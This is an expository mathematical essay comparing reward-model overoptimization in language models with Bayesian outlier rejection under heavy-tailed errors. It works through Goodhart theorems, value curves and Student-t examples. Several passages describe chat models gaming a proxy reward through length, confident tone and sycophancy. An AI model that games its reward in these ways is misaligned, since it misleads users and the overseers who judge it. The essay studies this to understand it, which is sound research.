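# Proxy optimization compared with Bayesian prior-data conflict, and where the comparison fails

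## A proxy score read as a noisy observation of value

Proxy optimization means choosing outputs, or training a system to produce them, by their score on a measurement that stands in for what the designer wants. The usual warning about it is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Marilyn Strathern's wording, quoted in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, called the prior, and revises it as data come in. Prior-data conflict arises when an observation points to values that were very improbable under the prior. According to Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, the most common form is an outlier in the data.

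Proxy optimization and Bayesian prior-data conflict share an equation in which the observed number equals the quantity of interest plus an error. In both, someone has to decide how much weight to give an extreme value. Statisticians have proved theorems about when a Bayesian should disregard an extreme observation. If those theorems carried over to proxies, a designer could use them to determine when a very high score brings no gain in what the score stands for.

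### A model's answers and their scores

When a chat model answers questions about baking, a second model, called the reward model, can give each answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the chat model to earn high scores from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also use AI judges in place of people, or programs such as unit tests that check answers directly. All these scores are easier to get than the judgements they replace.

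Call the number the proxy score, U. The true value, V, is how good an answer really is by the standard that the designer cares about. The error is the difference, X = U − V, so that

U = V + X.

The base policy is the distribution of answers that the chat model gives before anyone optimizes against the score. Suppose that a short, correct answer about bread dough has a true value of 2 and scores 1.8, while a long, confident, wrong one has a true value of 0 and scores 3. The errors are −0.2 and 3, so choosing by score selects the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues list length, an authoritative tone, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think) among the traits of answers that please an evaluator without being better.

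The equation U = V + X is true by definition, so it has content only when someone assumes something about X. The size of X is a poor guide to the harm, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates with a constant error. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the answers is exactly right and picking the top one does no damage. X also depends on the scale of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that picking the top answer from a batch depends only on how the scores rank. Replacing every score with its exponential leaves the same answer on top but completely changes U − V. Any claim about how the errors are distributed therefore presupposes that someone has put score and value on a common scale.

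### One reading and one prior

Now the Bayesian side. A nurse takes the temperature of a patient who seems well. Write θ for the true temperature, φ for the thermometer's error and x = θ + φ for the reading. The *prior* is what the nurse believes about θ before looking, say a normal distribution centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5. The *likelihood* is how probable the reading would be for each possible true temperature. A true temperature of θ yields the reading x only if the error happens to be x − θ, so if errors have density f, the likelihood is f(x − θ). Multiply the two, rescale so that the total probability is one, and the result is the *posterior*, the nurse's belief after the reading:

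p(θ | x) ∝ g(θ) f(x − θ), where g is the prior density.

Suppose that the thermometer's errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that it reads 41. The posterior then centres on 39, which is an odd thing to believe because it requires two unlikely events at once. A temperature of 39 is four standard deviations above what the nurse expected of the patient, and an error of 2 degrees is four standard deviations more than she expected of the thermometer. Each has odds of about one in 30,000. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, call this kind of compromise unrealistic. They review fifty years of work on models that favour one source over the other as the conflict grows. With such a model, the nurse either attributes the reading to thermometer error and stays near 37, which is *outlier rejection*, or gives up her prior and settles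 on a temperature close to 41.

The same algebra works for scores. Let g be the density of V among the answers of the base policy, let f be the density of X, and assume that the error is independent of the value. An answer of value v scores u exactly when its error is u − v. The joint density of value v and score u is therefore g(v) f(u − v), and among answers that score u the true value has density

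p(v | u) = g(v) f(u − v) / ∫ g(w) f(u − w) dw.

The average of this distribution is the *value curve*, m(u), which is the average true value of base-policy answers with proxy score u. Whether a high score is worth having depends on how m(u) changes as u grows. If error and value are dependent, the formula still holds with f(u − v | v) in place of f(u − v), but we can no longer draw conclusions about m(u) from the shape of f alone.

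| A Bayesian and one observation | A designer and a proxy score |
|---|---|
| Unknown quantity θ | True value V |
| Observation x | Proxy score U |
| Observation error φ | Proxy error X |
| Prior for θ | Distribution of V under the base policy |
| Posterior mean | Value curve m(u) |
| Observation rejected: the posterior returns to the prior | No gain: answers with extreme scores are no better on average than the base policy's |
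| Prior rejected: the posterior follows the observation | Nearly full gain: almost a point of value for each point of score |
| Compromise | Proportional gain: a fixed share of each point |

Kwa and colleagues call the "no gain" outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The table is derived here by writing the two models side by side. Gui and colleagues come closest to it, since they describe a prior and a posterior over rewards and study an equivalent of m(u), but they cite none of the Bayesian papers on outliers.

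### The normal case

Let V and X both be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let an answer score 6. The posterior density is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(6 − v)²/2).

The exponent equals −(v − 3)² − 9, so the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 3 with variance 1/2. An answer that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, and the other 3 points are luck. In general, for independent normal value and error where the error averages zero,

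m(u) = μ + (u − μ) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where μ is the base policy's average value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give this formula for a "gold" reward plus noise. With a noisier reward model, say an error variance of 9, a score of 6 implies an expected value of only 0.6.

However bad the noise, m(u) here is a straight line with a positive slope, so expected value always rises with the score, but by less than the score does. The slope can stay positive even when value and error are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that if the two are jointly normal, raising the proxy still raises value as long as value has a larger variance than the error. This is the same compromise as in the thermometer example, and it is a good result for a designer.

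This case does not support conclusions about proxies in general, because the straight line depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in normal distributions.

### Tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of extreme values falls more slowly than every exponential. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is very light-tailed. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that fewer than 1% of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. If an error's chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, about 51% of the draws above 4 are also above 5, and the share rises further out, so that about 93% of the draws above 40 are also above 41. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts as light-tailed. With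 rate 1, 37% of the draws above 4 are also above 5, and the same share of the draws above 40 are also above 41.

These percentages explain the normal result. If each further unit of error is much less probable than the last, and the same is true of value, the most likely way to reach a score of 6 is with a moderate amount of each. Heavy tails reverse this. Most heavy-tailed distributions that come up in practice are also *subexponential*, a slightly stricter property which means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one large draw is almost always responsible. So if the error is subexponential and the value has a much lighter tail, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error and an answer of ordinary value, and m(u) falls back to the base policy's average, which is the outlier rejection in the designer's column of the table.

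### How hard the optimizer pushes

The simplest way to optimize against a score is *best-of-n*: draw n answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 16 and the standard normal value and error used above, the winner scores about 2.5 on average and has a true value of about 1.25. Gui and colleagues observe that at n = 64 roughly half of the selected answers are above the 99th percentile of scores, so a defect that affects one answer in a hundred can determine what the user sees while barely changing any average. Best-of-n is a kind of *score-only reweighting*, which is any change to the base policy that makes an answer more or less likely according to its proxy score alone. For these methods, the comparison with a Bayesian who conditions on a score is exact.

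Researchers often use *KL divergence* to measure how far an optimized policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, to try to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate.

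*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator has three possible outputs. Their probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true values, measured as acceptability, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward ranks the third output highest. Switching from the base policy to one that always gives the third output lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.4, at a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats. Error independent of value could not produce this drop, because selecting for high scores would then never do worse on average than not selecting.

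*Overoptimization* occurs when true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues produced it deliberately. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model against the imitations. The large model's score rose and then fell. They noted that this can't happen in the normal case, where expected true value rises in a straight line with the proxy score, so either the errors in their proxies had some other distribution or something besides independent noise was involved.

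### Two differences

The first difference between the columns of the table is in the prior. The nurse's prior is a belief about one patient's temperature, while the designer's "prior", g, is the frequency distribution of the true values of all the base policy's answers, which graders could plot. The algebra is the same either way (the nurse's prior may well come from past patients), but a statistician can choose the tails of the distributions and a designer can't. Andrade and Omey describe deliberately putting heavy-tailed distributions into a model so that a conflict resolves in favour of the source that the analyst finds more credible. The tails of V and X are facts about a policy and a reward model, and the designer has to find out what they are. Taking a patient's temperature doesn't change it, but training alters the policy and with it the distribution of V, so the tails can also change.

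The second difference is in which outcome counts as success. O'Hagan and Pericchi regard rejection as more reasonable than compromise because it protects the nurse from a broken thermometer. But for a designer who has drawn a million answers from a model to find one with a very high score, rejection means that the chosen answer is no better than the first one drawn, and the search was wasted. Compromise would leave the designer with some improvement.

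A policy in training receives many thousands of scores, and each round of scoring changes what it writes next, whereas the nurse got a reading of 41 without looking for one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* lists two strong assumptions behind its results, independence and the idea that optimization is like conditioning, and notes that real systems violate both. A theorem about one passive observation may therefore not describe a process that searches for high scores.

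## How heavy tails lead a Bayesian to reject an observation

In 1961 Bruno de Finetti described how a Bayesian could discount an outlier without a special rule for deleting it. Suppose several people measure the same length with instruments of unknown quality, so that each measurement has its own unknown error variance. A measurement far from the others is evidence that its error variance is large, and since a Bayesian weights measurements by their precision (one over the variance), it gets less weight. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea from de Finetti to Dennis Lindley and then Philip Dawid. Lindley suggested in 1968 that conclusions would be less sensitive to outliers under heavy-tailed distributions than under normal ones, and in 1973 Dawid established conditions under which this is true.

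For one common family of distributions, the link between unknown variances and heavy tails is exact. If each error is normal, but the precision varies from one measurement to the next according to a gamma distribution, the errors as a whole follow Student's t distribution. Its density falls as a power of the distance, 1/r^(ν+1), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. A short calculation gives the expected precision of a measurement that lies r units from the true value:

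(ν + 1) / (ν + r²).

With ν = 5, the measurement's precision is 1.2 if it equals the estimate and 0.057 if it is 10 units away. A measurement's pull on the estimate is its distance r from the estimate times its precision, or 6r/(5 + r²). The pull grows until r is about 2.2 and then shrinks. With normal errors of variance 1, the pull is r, so it keeps growing with distance.

Suppose five measurements are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and we move a sixth, z, steadily away from them. With a flat prior and t errors of unit scale and 5 degrees of freedom, the most probable true value is the point where the pulls of the six measurements cancel. With normal errors, it is the average of all six.

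| z | Most probable value, t errors | Most probable value, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.92 |
| 30 | 1.55 | 6.25 |
| z → ∞ | 1.50 | grows without limit |

Up to z = 3 the two models give nearly the same estimate. Beyond that, the normal model's estimate keeps rising with z, while the t model's falls back to roughly what the other five observations imply. Moving z from 5 to 10 cuts its pull on the t model's estimate by a little under half, and the estimate's distance from 1.5 shrinks in the same proportion. Rejection is therefore gradual, and an observation at 5 shifts the estimate more than one at 30 because at 5 it could still be an ordinary measurement.

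### Compromise, rejection and two peaks

When a single observation conflicts with a prior, the outcome depends on the tails of both the prior and the error distribution. In the earlier example of the nurse's thermometer, the prior is centred on 37 °C, the reading is 41 °C, and the prior and the errors both have a scale of 0.5 °C.

With a normal prior and normal errors, the posterior again centres on a compromise value of 39. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) attributes this compromise to the normal distribution's thin tails.

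If the prior is still normal but the thermometer has Cauchy errors, the posterior mean is about 37.1. The Cauchy distribution is Student's t with one degree of freedom. Its density falls only as 1/r² for a large error r, so the nurse concludes that the thermometer has malfunctioned. A reading of 45 would leave her estimate even closer to 37.

If the prior is also Cauchy, the posterior has two peaks, near 37.1 and 40.9, each about four and a half times as high as the density at 39. One of the two sources must be badly wrong, but she can't tell which from the model. The posterior mean is still 39, as in the normal case, so she can't tell from the mean alone whether it reflects a real compromise or an unresolved conflict.

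### When the posterior returns to the prior

Dawid worked with the model from the thermometer example, x = θ + φ, where the prior density is g and the error density is f. The reason for his conditions is easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the posterior by f(x):

p(θ | x) = g(θ) · [f(x − θ)/f(x)] / ∫ g(w) · [f(x − w)/f(x)] dw.

If both ratios in square brackets were 1, the right-hand side would be g(θ), so the posterior would equal the prior. Under Dawid's conditions, we can replace both ratios with 1 as x goes to infinity.

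One condition is that the error density becomes flat far out, meaning that for any fixed θ the ratio f(x − θ)/f(x) approaches 1 as x grows. A huge reading is then almost equally probable under every ordinary temperature, so it can't help the nurse choose among them. With Cauchy errors, a reading of 41 is 1.8 times as probable if the patient's temperature is 38 as if it is 37, and for a reading of 47 the factor drops to 1.2. With normal errors, the factor is already about 1.2 million at 41 and grows with higher readings.

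If the patient's true temperature is close to the reading x, the error is small, so the ratio is very large. Flatness does not prevent this. Dawid therefore also requires the prior to have a thinner tail than the error distribution, thin enough that true values near x contribute nothing to the integral in the limit.

Andrade and O'Hagan credit O'Hagan (1979) with conditions that are easier to verify than Dawid's. A simple calculus test for flatness is whether the slope of log f goes to zero far out in the tails. Apart from its sign, that slope is the pull in the six-observation example, so the requirement is that an observation's pull fades with distance.

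Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, compare the two tails directly. Once the error density is suitably flat, the posterior density returns to the prior if

g(y)/f(y) → 0 as y → ∞,

and the posterior mean returns to the prior mean if

y · g(y)/f(y) → 0 as y → ∞.

An extreme observation x can come from an ordinary true value and an extreme error, with density roughly f(x), or from an extreme true value and an ordinary error, with density roughly g(x). So g(x)/f(x) is approximately the odds that the true value is extreme. The mean needs the stronger condition because, when x is large, even a small probability that the true value is near x can shift the mean.

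For example, take a prior that follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and errors that follow one with 2, both centred on zero with unit scale. The tails fall as 1/y⁴ and 1/y³, so g(y)/f(y) shrinks like 3.3/y. At x = 100, the posterior puts about 3% of its probability near 100 and almost all the rest near zero. The share near x falls towards zero as x grows, so the model rejects the outlier. But the posterior mean settles at about 3.3 instead of returning to zero, because the probability near x shrinks as fast as x grows.

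### Credence

O'Hagan (1990) introduced a measure of tail weight for such comparisons. If a density falls like |x|^(−c), its *credence* is c. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has credence ν + 1, so the Cauchy has credence 2. Andrade and O'Hagan extend the measure by assigning infinite credence to every light-tailed distribution. In a conflict, a Bayesian rejects the source with the lower credence. For power-law tails, the conditions of Desgagné and Angers imply that the posterior density returns to the prior if the prior's credence is higher than the error's. The posterior mean also returns to the prior mean if the prior's credence is higher by more than 1.

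Andrade and O'Hagan distinguish precision from credence, explaining that variance determines how much weight a source gets when the sources broadly agree, while credence determines it when they conflict. Suppose the nurse has a good thermometer whose errors follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of only 0.1, and her prior is normal as before. A reading of 37.5 brings her estimate to within a tenth of a degree of the reading, because the thermometer is much more precise than her prior. A reading of 41 leaves her estimate at about 37.3. She relies on the thermometer almost completely for plausible temperatures and hardly at all for implausible ones, which is consistent because a thermometer can be very accurate on most days and still occasionally give a wildly wrong reading.

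Andrade and O'Hagan use "heavy-tailed" more narrowly than usual. They require a density f to be *regularly varying*, meaning that f(λx)/f(x) approaches a fixed power of λ as x grows. The lognormal density falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power, so it is heavy-tailed in the ordinary sense and light-tailed in theirs. Yet far out in the tail, a fixed shift changes a lognormal density by a vanishing proportion. With a normal prior, it therefore leads to rejection of large observations, although its infinite credence in their scheme would suggest otherwise. Rejection does not require power-law tails, though they are easier to compare.

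### Rejecting the prior instead

Nothing in the equation x = θ + φ says which of the two terms is the "real" quantity and which is the error. Dawid used this symmetry to get a second theorem from the first. Given the reading, the error has posterior density

p(φ | x) ∝ f(φ) g(x − φ),

which is the earlier formula with f and g exchanged. So if the prior has the flat tail and the error the thinner one, the posterior for the error returns to what the nurse expected of the thermometer in the first place. The true value is then the reading minus an ordinary error. She has given up her prior and believes the instrument.

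With a Cauchy prior, normal thermometer errors and a reading of 41, her posterior mean is about 40.9, the mirror image of the 37.1 above. A Cauchy distribution for the thermometer's errors leads her to reject the reading, while the same distribution for patients' temperatures leads her to accept it. Because of this *duality*, a heavy tail is not by itself a reason to distrust an observation.

Gagnon studied how well this works for priors on regression coefficients, the numbers that relate an outcome to several explanatory variables. He distinguishes a prior centred in the wrong place from one that is far too narrow. A heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t works reasonably well when it is misplaced, although it still has a small influence on the result. It fails when it is extremely narrow, because as its scale shrinks to zero, its tails shrink too and the whole distribution collapses to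 a single point. The analyst's overconfidence then still affects the result, and Gagnon proposes priors whose tails stay constant instead of falling.

### Errors with thinner tails

With normal errors, a Bayesian never rejects an observation, whatever the prior. Raising the reading from x to x′, with the error variance fixed at σ², multiplies the posterior density at each θ by exp(θ(x′ − x)/σ²), up to a constant factor. This multiplier increases with θ, so probability shifts towards higher temperatures and the posterior mean rises. If the prior rules out temperatures above 42, the nurse's estimate approaches 42 as the readings rise and never turns back towards 37.

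Double-exponential errors, with density proportional to exp(−|φ|/b), fall between the two cases. Their tails are not flat on any scale, because f(x − θ)/f(x) approaches exp(θ/b) rather than 1 as x grows. But this limit does not depend on x, so if the prior's tail is thin enough, the posterior converges to a fixed distribution proportional to g(θ) exp(θ/b). If the nurse's thermometer has double-exponential errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and her prior is still normal, her estimate levels off at about 37.7, and readings of 41 and 45 give practically the same result. Statisticians call this *bounded influence*, meaning that an extreme observation can shift the conclusion only by a limited amount. Here, that shift does not fade as the observation becomes more extreme.

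The requirement on the prior matters here too. If the prior is also double-exponential with the same scale b, the product g(θ) f(x − θ) is the same for every θ between the prior's centre and the reading. The nurse then considers every temperature from 37 to 41 equally probable, and her posterior mean rises by half a degree for each degree the reading rises.

### What the theorems assume, and later extensions

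All these results concern a *location* model, in which changing the unknown quantity shifts the distribution of the observation without changing its shape. They also require the error to be independent of the true value, so the same density f applies for every θ. The analyst also has to specify how f and g behave in the tails, where there may be little or no data to check the choice.

Sliding turns out to be essential for complete rejection. Andrade and O'Hagan consider an unknown spread, σ, in place of an unknown location. If the data density falls as 1/y^(ρ+1) and the prior for σ has a sufficiently thinner tail, the posterior converges to

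σ^ρ p(σ) / ∫ s^ρ p(s) ds,

where p is the prior for σ. The observation's exact size has dropped out, but a factor σ^ρ remains and favours larger spreads. A power-law density far out barely changes when it slides by a fixed amount, whereas stretching it by a factor of two multiplies its height there by a constant that never approaches 1. Andrade and O'Hagan call the outcome partial rejection. The analyst goes on believing that the data are more variable than she had thought, however ridiculous the observation is.

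O'Hagan and Pericchi acknowledged in 2012 that the theory did not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use. Some of that gap has since closed. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, lists extensions to linear regression, generalized linear models (which handle outcomes such as counts) and models of survival times. His example has 20 points scattered around a line of slope 1. As he raises the last point step by step, the line fitted with normal errors tilts to follow it, while the line fitted with t errors does not.

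His theorem for regression allows several outliers. If the errors have a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and outliers make up less than 1/(ν + 1) of the data, the posterior converges to the one based on the remaining data, apart from a trace in the spread like the one Andrade and O'Hagan found. For 10 degrees of freedom the limit is one point in eleven. When Gagnon exceeded it by raising three of the 20 points together, the t regression followed them much as the normal one did. Errors with still heavier tails, which fall like 1/|z| times a power of 1/log|z|, remove the trace and allow outliers in up to half the data. But when there are no outliers, a heavy-tailed model uses the data less efficiently than a normal one. In *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, Gagnon and Desgagné (2026) put the efficiency of the usual choice, a t distribution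 with 4 degrees of freedom, at around 90%.

In the same paper, Gagnon and Desgagné show the risk of relying on limits by reanalysing an experiment in which researchers gave rats electric shocks and timed their passage through a box. The data contain many outliers for their size, and these are not very far from the other points. In theory, a model with very heavy logarithmic tails completely rejects outliers once they are distant enough, but here the outliers visibly tilted its fitted line. Student's t models with about 1 degree of freedom handled the same data well, although their tails are thinner. The order of the tails determines what happens to an infinitely distant observation, but the shape of the density nearer the centre can matter more for one at a moderate distance.

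## The case that the rejection theorems apply to proxy scores

The best reason to expect the outlier theorems to hold for proxy scores is that Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, who were studying proxies, proved nearly the same theorem, apparently without knowing the statistical work. Dawid had published his version in 1973, for a single observation and in different terms. Thomas and Kwa published theirs in May 2023 in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. They worked out what happens to the average true value when a designer accepts any output with a proxy score of at least t, and t rises. They relied on a textbook about heavy-tailed distributions and said they hadn't seen their results elsewhere in the literature. Kwa and colleagues restated both results in 2024 as their Theorems 5 and 6.

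### Two theorems about high thresholds

Both theorems assume that the error X is independent of the true value V. In a reply below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a co-author defends this as a reasonable toy model because the features that raise a rating for no good reason, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, are mostly not the features that make a plan good. The co-author concedes in the same reply that real proxies probably violate the assumption.

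Write F̄_X(t) for the probability that the error exceeds t, and F̄_V(t) for the probability that the value does. Theorem 5 requires that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that for some power p greater than 1,

t^p · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]. This means that if an extreme value is rarer than an equally extreme error, by a factor that grows faster than t, then as the threshold t rises, the average value of the outputs that pass it approaches the average value of random outputs.

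Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. Its condition is

F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞,

so that each further unit of error eventually becomes rarer without limit. Normal errors satisfy this. Then, for any V with a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The tail of V doesn't matter, and neither does the size of the error, although a large error makes the growth slow.

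The proof of Theorem 6 takes a few lines. Choose any target c. An output worth less than c needs an error of more than t − c to reach the threshold, while an output worth more than c + 1 can reach it with one unit less. Therefore

P(V < c | U ≥ t) / P(V > c + 1 | U ≥ t) ≤ [F̄_X(t − c) / F̄_X(t − c − 1)] · 1 / P(V > c + 1).

The ratio in square brackets goes to zero by assumption, so the share of selected outputs worth less than c also goes to zero. Since c was arbitrary, the average value of the selected outputs grows without bound.

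*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also gives a short proof that, when the error is independent of V, selecting scores above a threshold never lowers the average of V, so at worst the search gains nothing. If the error is fixed at x, a score of at least t means that V is at least t − x, and the average of V above any cutoff is at least its overall average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when the error varies.

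### Why extreme scores come from ordinary outputs

The proof of Theorem 5 is longer. Among outputs that score at least t, the density of true value is proportional to g(v) · F̄_X(t − v), because an output of value v needs an error of at least t − v. Dividing by F̄_X(t) turns the second factor into a weight,

Q(v) = F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t),

and the average value of the selected outputs is ∫ v g(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ g(v) Q(v) dv. If Q were 1 everywhere, this would equal E[V]. Dawid's argument uses the same device, with error densities where this one has tail probabilities.

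Since Q is far from 1 for large v, the proof splits the line into four regions at −h, h and t − h, where h grows slowly with t. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, V is standard normal, t = 1,000 and h = 10.

Nearly all outputs have values between −10 and 10, and over that range Q varies only from 0.97 to 1.03. An output in this range needs an error of between 990 and 1,010 to score 1,000, and an error of 1,010 is almost as probable as one of 990. Selection therefore barely changes the distribution of value within this range.

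Values below −10 are rare to begin with and need even larger errors, so they contribute almost nothing.

Outputs with values above 990 need only an ordinary error to reach the threshold. If V is normal, they are too rare to matter, but if V has a heavier tail, they can make the result fail. Each such output adds roughly t to the average, so for the result to hold, these outputs must become rare relative to extreme errors faster than 1/t. The condition with p > 1 guarantees this.

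That leaves values between 10 and 990, where value and error are both unusually large and neither is enough alone. Subexponential errors make such combinations negligible. Even if V had the same tail as X, an even split of 500 and 500 would be more than a hundred million times less probable than nearly 1,000 from one and an ordinary amount from the other. With normal distributions, the even split is the most probable, which is why the normal case ends in compromise.

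### The same condition in both literatures

A posterior mean concerns one observed score, while Theorem 5 concerns every score above a threshold. The value curve m(u) connects the two. If q(u) is the density of scores under the base policy, then

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ₜ^∞ m(u) q(u) du / ∫ₜ^∞ q(u) du.

The average value above a threshold t is a weighted average of m(u) over u > t. If m(u) approaches a limit as u grows, these averages approach the same limit as t rises. So whenever the posterior mean returns to the prior mean under Desgagné and Angers's theorem, the average value above a rising threshold returns to the base policy's average. This step follows from the two sets of definitions, but neither literature contains it.

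The converse does not hold in general, because m(u) could oscillate while its averages converge. Theorem 5 also makes weaker assumptions about the error, which need not have a density. This matters for discrete proxies, such as the number of unit tests a program passes.

The tail conditions agree as well. Suppose the error density falls as x^(−a) and the value density as v^(−b) in the far tail, with b above 2 so that V has a finite mean. The tail probabilities then fall as t^(−(a−1)) and t^(−(b−1)), so the expression in Theorem 5 behaves like t^(p+a−b). It goes to zero for some p above 1 exactly when b > a + 1. Desgagné and Angers's condition for the mean also requires the prior's credence (here b) to exceed the error's (here a) by more than 1.

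Even the condition that rules out moderate combinations has a counterpart. Desgagné and Angers require f(z/2)² / (f(z) · k(z/2)) to stay bounded, where k is a suitable heavy-tailed density that the analyst may choose. Roughly, two contributions of z/2 must be much less probable than one contribution of z. They show that power laws and densities whose tails fall like exp(−δ|z|^γ), with γ below 1, meet all their conditions. Kwa and colleagues give the same two families, along with the lognormal, as examples of subexponential errors.

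Andrade and Omey brought subexponential distributions into the study of conflicting information a decade before the work on proxies. One of their theorems states that if the error density f is subexponential and the prior density g is of smaller order in the tail, then the density q of the sum, divided by f, approaches 1. Far enough out, scores are therefore distributed like the errors. Rejection follows because the posterior density g(v) f(u − v)/q(u) reduces to g(v) wherever f is flat. Gagnon points out that the integral in the denominator, q(u), is the main reason such limits are hard to study.

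Andrade and Omey also treat the case where the two tails are proportional, with g(x) ≈ α f(x). The density of the sum is then (1 + α) times f, so a share 1/(1 + α) of outputs with an extreme score have ordinary value, and the rest have an extreme score because their value is extreme. Andrade and Omey claim that the posterior returns to the non-outlying information in this case too, but this contradicts their own formula, which leaves a share α/(1 + α) of the probability near the outlier. When α = 1, an output with an extreme score is equally likely to have ordinary or extreme value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates this with pictures of two equally heavy tails.

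As in Dawid's duality, Thomas and Kwa swap the roles of V and X in their theorem when the value V has a heavier tail than the error X. They conclude that all the selection pressure then goes into value rather than error.

### When the average improves and the typical output doesn't

The statistical version adds a separate condition for the posterior density. The density returns to the prior when b > a, while the mean does so only when b > a + 1. When b is between a and a + 1, the typical high-scoring output is no better than a random one, although the average keeps growing.

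The odds that an output with a score near u owes that score to an extreme value are about g(u)/f(u), which is proportional to u^(−(b−a)). An output with such a value is worth about u, so the average value grows in proportion to u^(1−(b−a)).

If a = 3, b = 3.5, and the two densities have the same leading constant, then g(u)/f(u) = 1/√u. Among outputs that score near 10,000, about 1% have a true value near 10,000, and the rest have ordinary values. The average value is about 100, nearly all of it from the 1%. At a score of 1,000,000, only one output in a thousand has an extreme value, but the average rises to about 1,000. The threshold version behaves similarly, with an average value of about 133 over all scores above 10,000.

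| Power-law tails | Typical output with an extreme score | Average value m(u) |
|---|---|---|
| b > a + 1 | Ordinary | Returns to the base policy's average |
| b = a + 1 | Ordinary | Settles at a constant above that average |
| a < b < a + 1 | Ordinary | Grows as u^(1−(b−a)) |
| b = a | Ordinary or extreme, in fixed proportions | Grows as a fixed share of u |
| b < a | Extreme value | Grows almost one for one with u |

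Whether the middle row counts as a success depends on what the designer does next. If she can inspect a few hundred of the outputs that score near 10,000, she will probably find one worth having. If she deploys the first one she gets, she will almost certainly gain nothing, and the good average will mislead her.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers sampling a very large number of documents from a machine and keeping those that people rate highly as plans for aligning AI. Thomas and Kwa conclude that if the quality of plans is heavy-tailed, rating errors must not be "much heavier-tailed" than quality. For power laws, "much" means a difference of one in the tail exponent if the average quality of the kept plans matters, and any difference at all if the quality of a single plan matters.

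### Errors at the exponential borderline

Theorems 5 and 6 leave a gap between them. Let the errors be double-exponential with rate 1 and let V be standard normal. As with the nurse's double-exponential thermometer, the posterior converges to a fixed distribution, here proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(v), which is proportional to exp(−(v − 1)²/2),

a normal distribution centred on 1. However high the score, the expected value levels off at 1.

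Theorem 5 doesn't apply because the error is not subexponential. Theorem 6 doesn't apply either, because F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) stays at 1/e (about 0.37) instead of approaching zero. In general, for exponential error with rate λ and a normal V with variance σ², the gain levels off at λσ².

A gain of 1, which is one standard deviation of true value, is a real improvement but a small one for a long search. A designer who could grade outputs by their true value would gain slightly more, 1.03 on average, by drawing four and keeping the best.

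The example also shows that one summary by Kwa and colleagues is too broad. They claim that if the error is light-tailed and independent of value, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high value. Their definition of light-tailed includes the double exponential. But in this example, the optimal policy has an average value of only 1/β when the penalty coefficient β is above 1, and the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less. No reweighting based only on the score can raise the average above 1, because m(u) never exceeds 1. The claim needs error tails lighter than every exponential, as Theorem 6 does.

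### Reading the value curve from the scores

If V is normal, a designer can obtain the whole value curve, and not just its limit, from the distribution of scores. Let V be standard normal and independent of the error. The density of scores is

q(u) = ∫ φ(u − x) f(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of φ(v) is −v φ(v). Differentiating under the integral therefore multiplies each term by −(u − x), which is minus the true value, so q′(u) = −m(u) q(u). Rearranged,

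m(u) = −(d/du) log q(u).

When the true value V is standard normal, its expected value at a given score is minus the slope of the log density of scores at that point. This is a case of Tweedie's formula, which Cunningham (2026) applies to sums of a normal component and another component in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*. If V is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its expected value at score u is μ − σ² (d/du) log q(u), where q is the density of scores.

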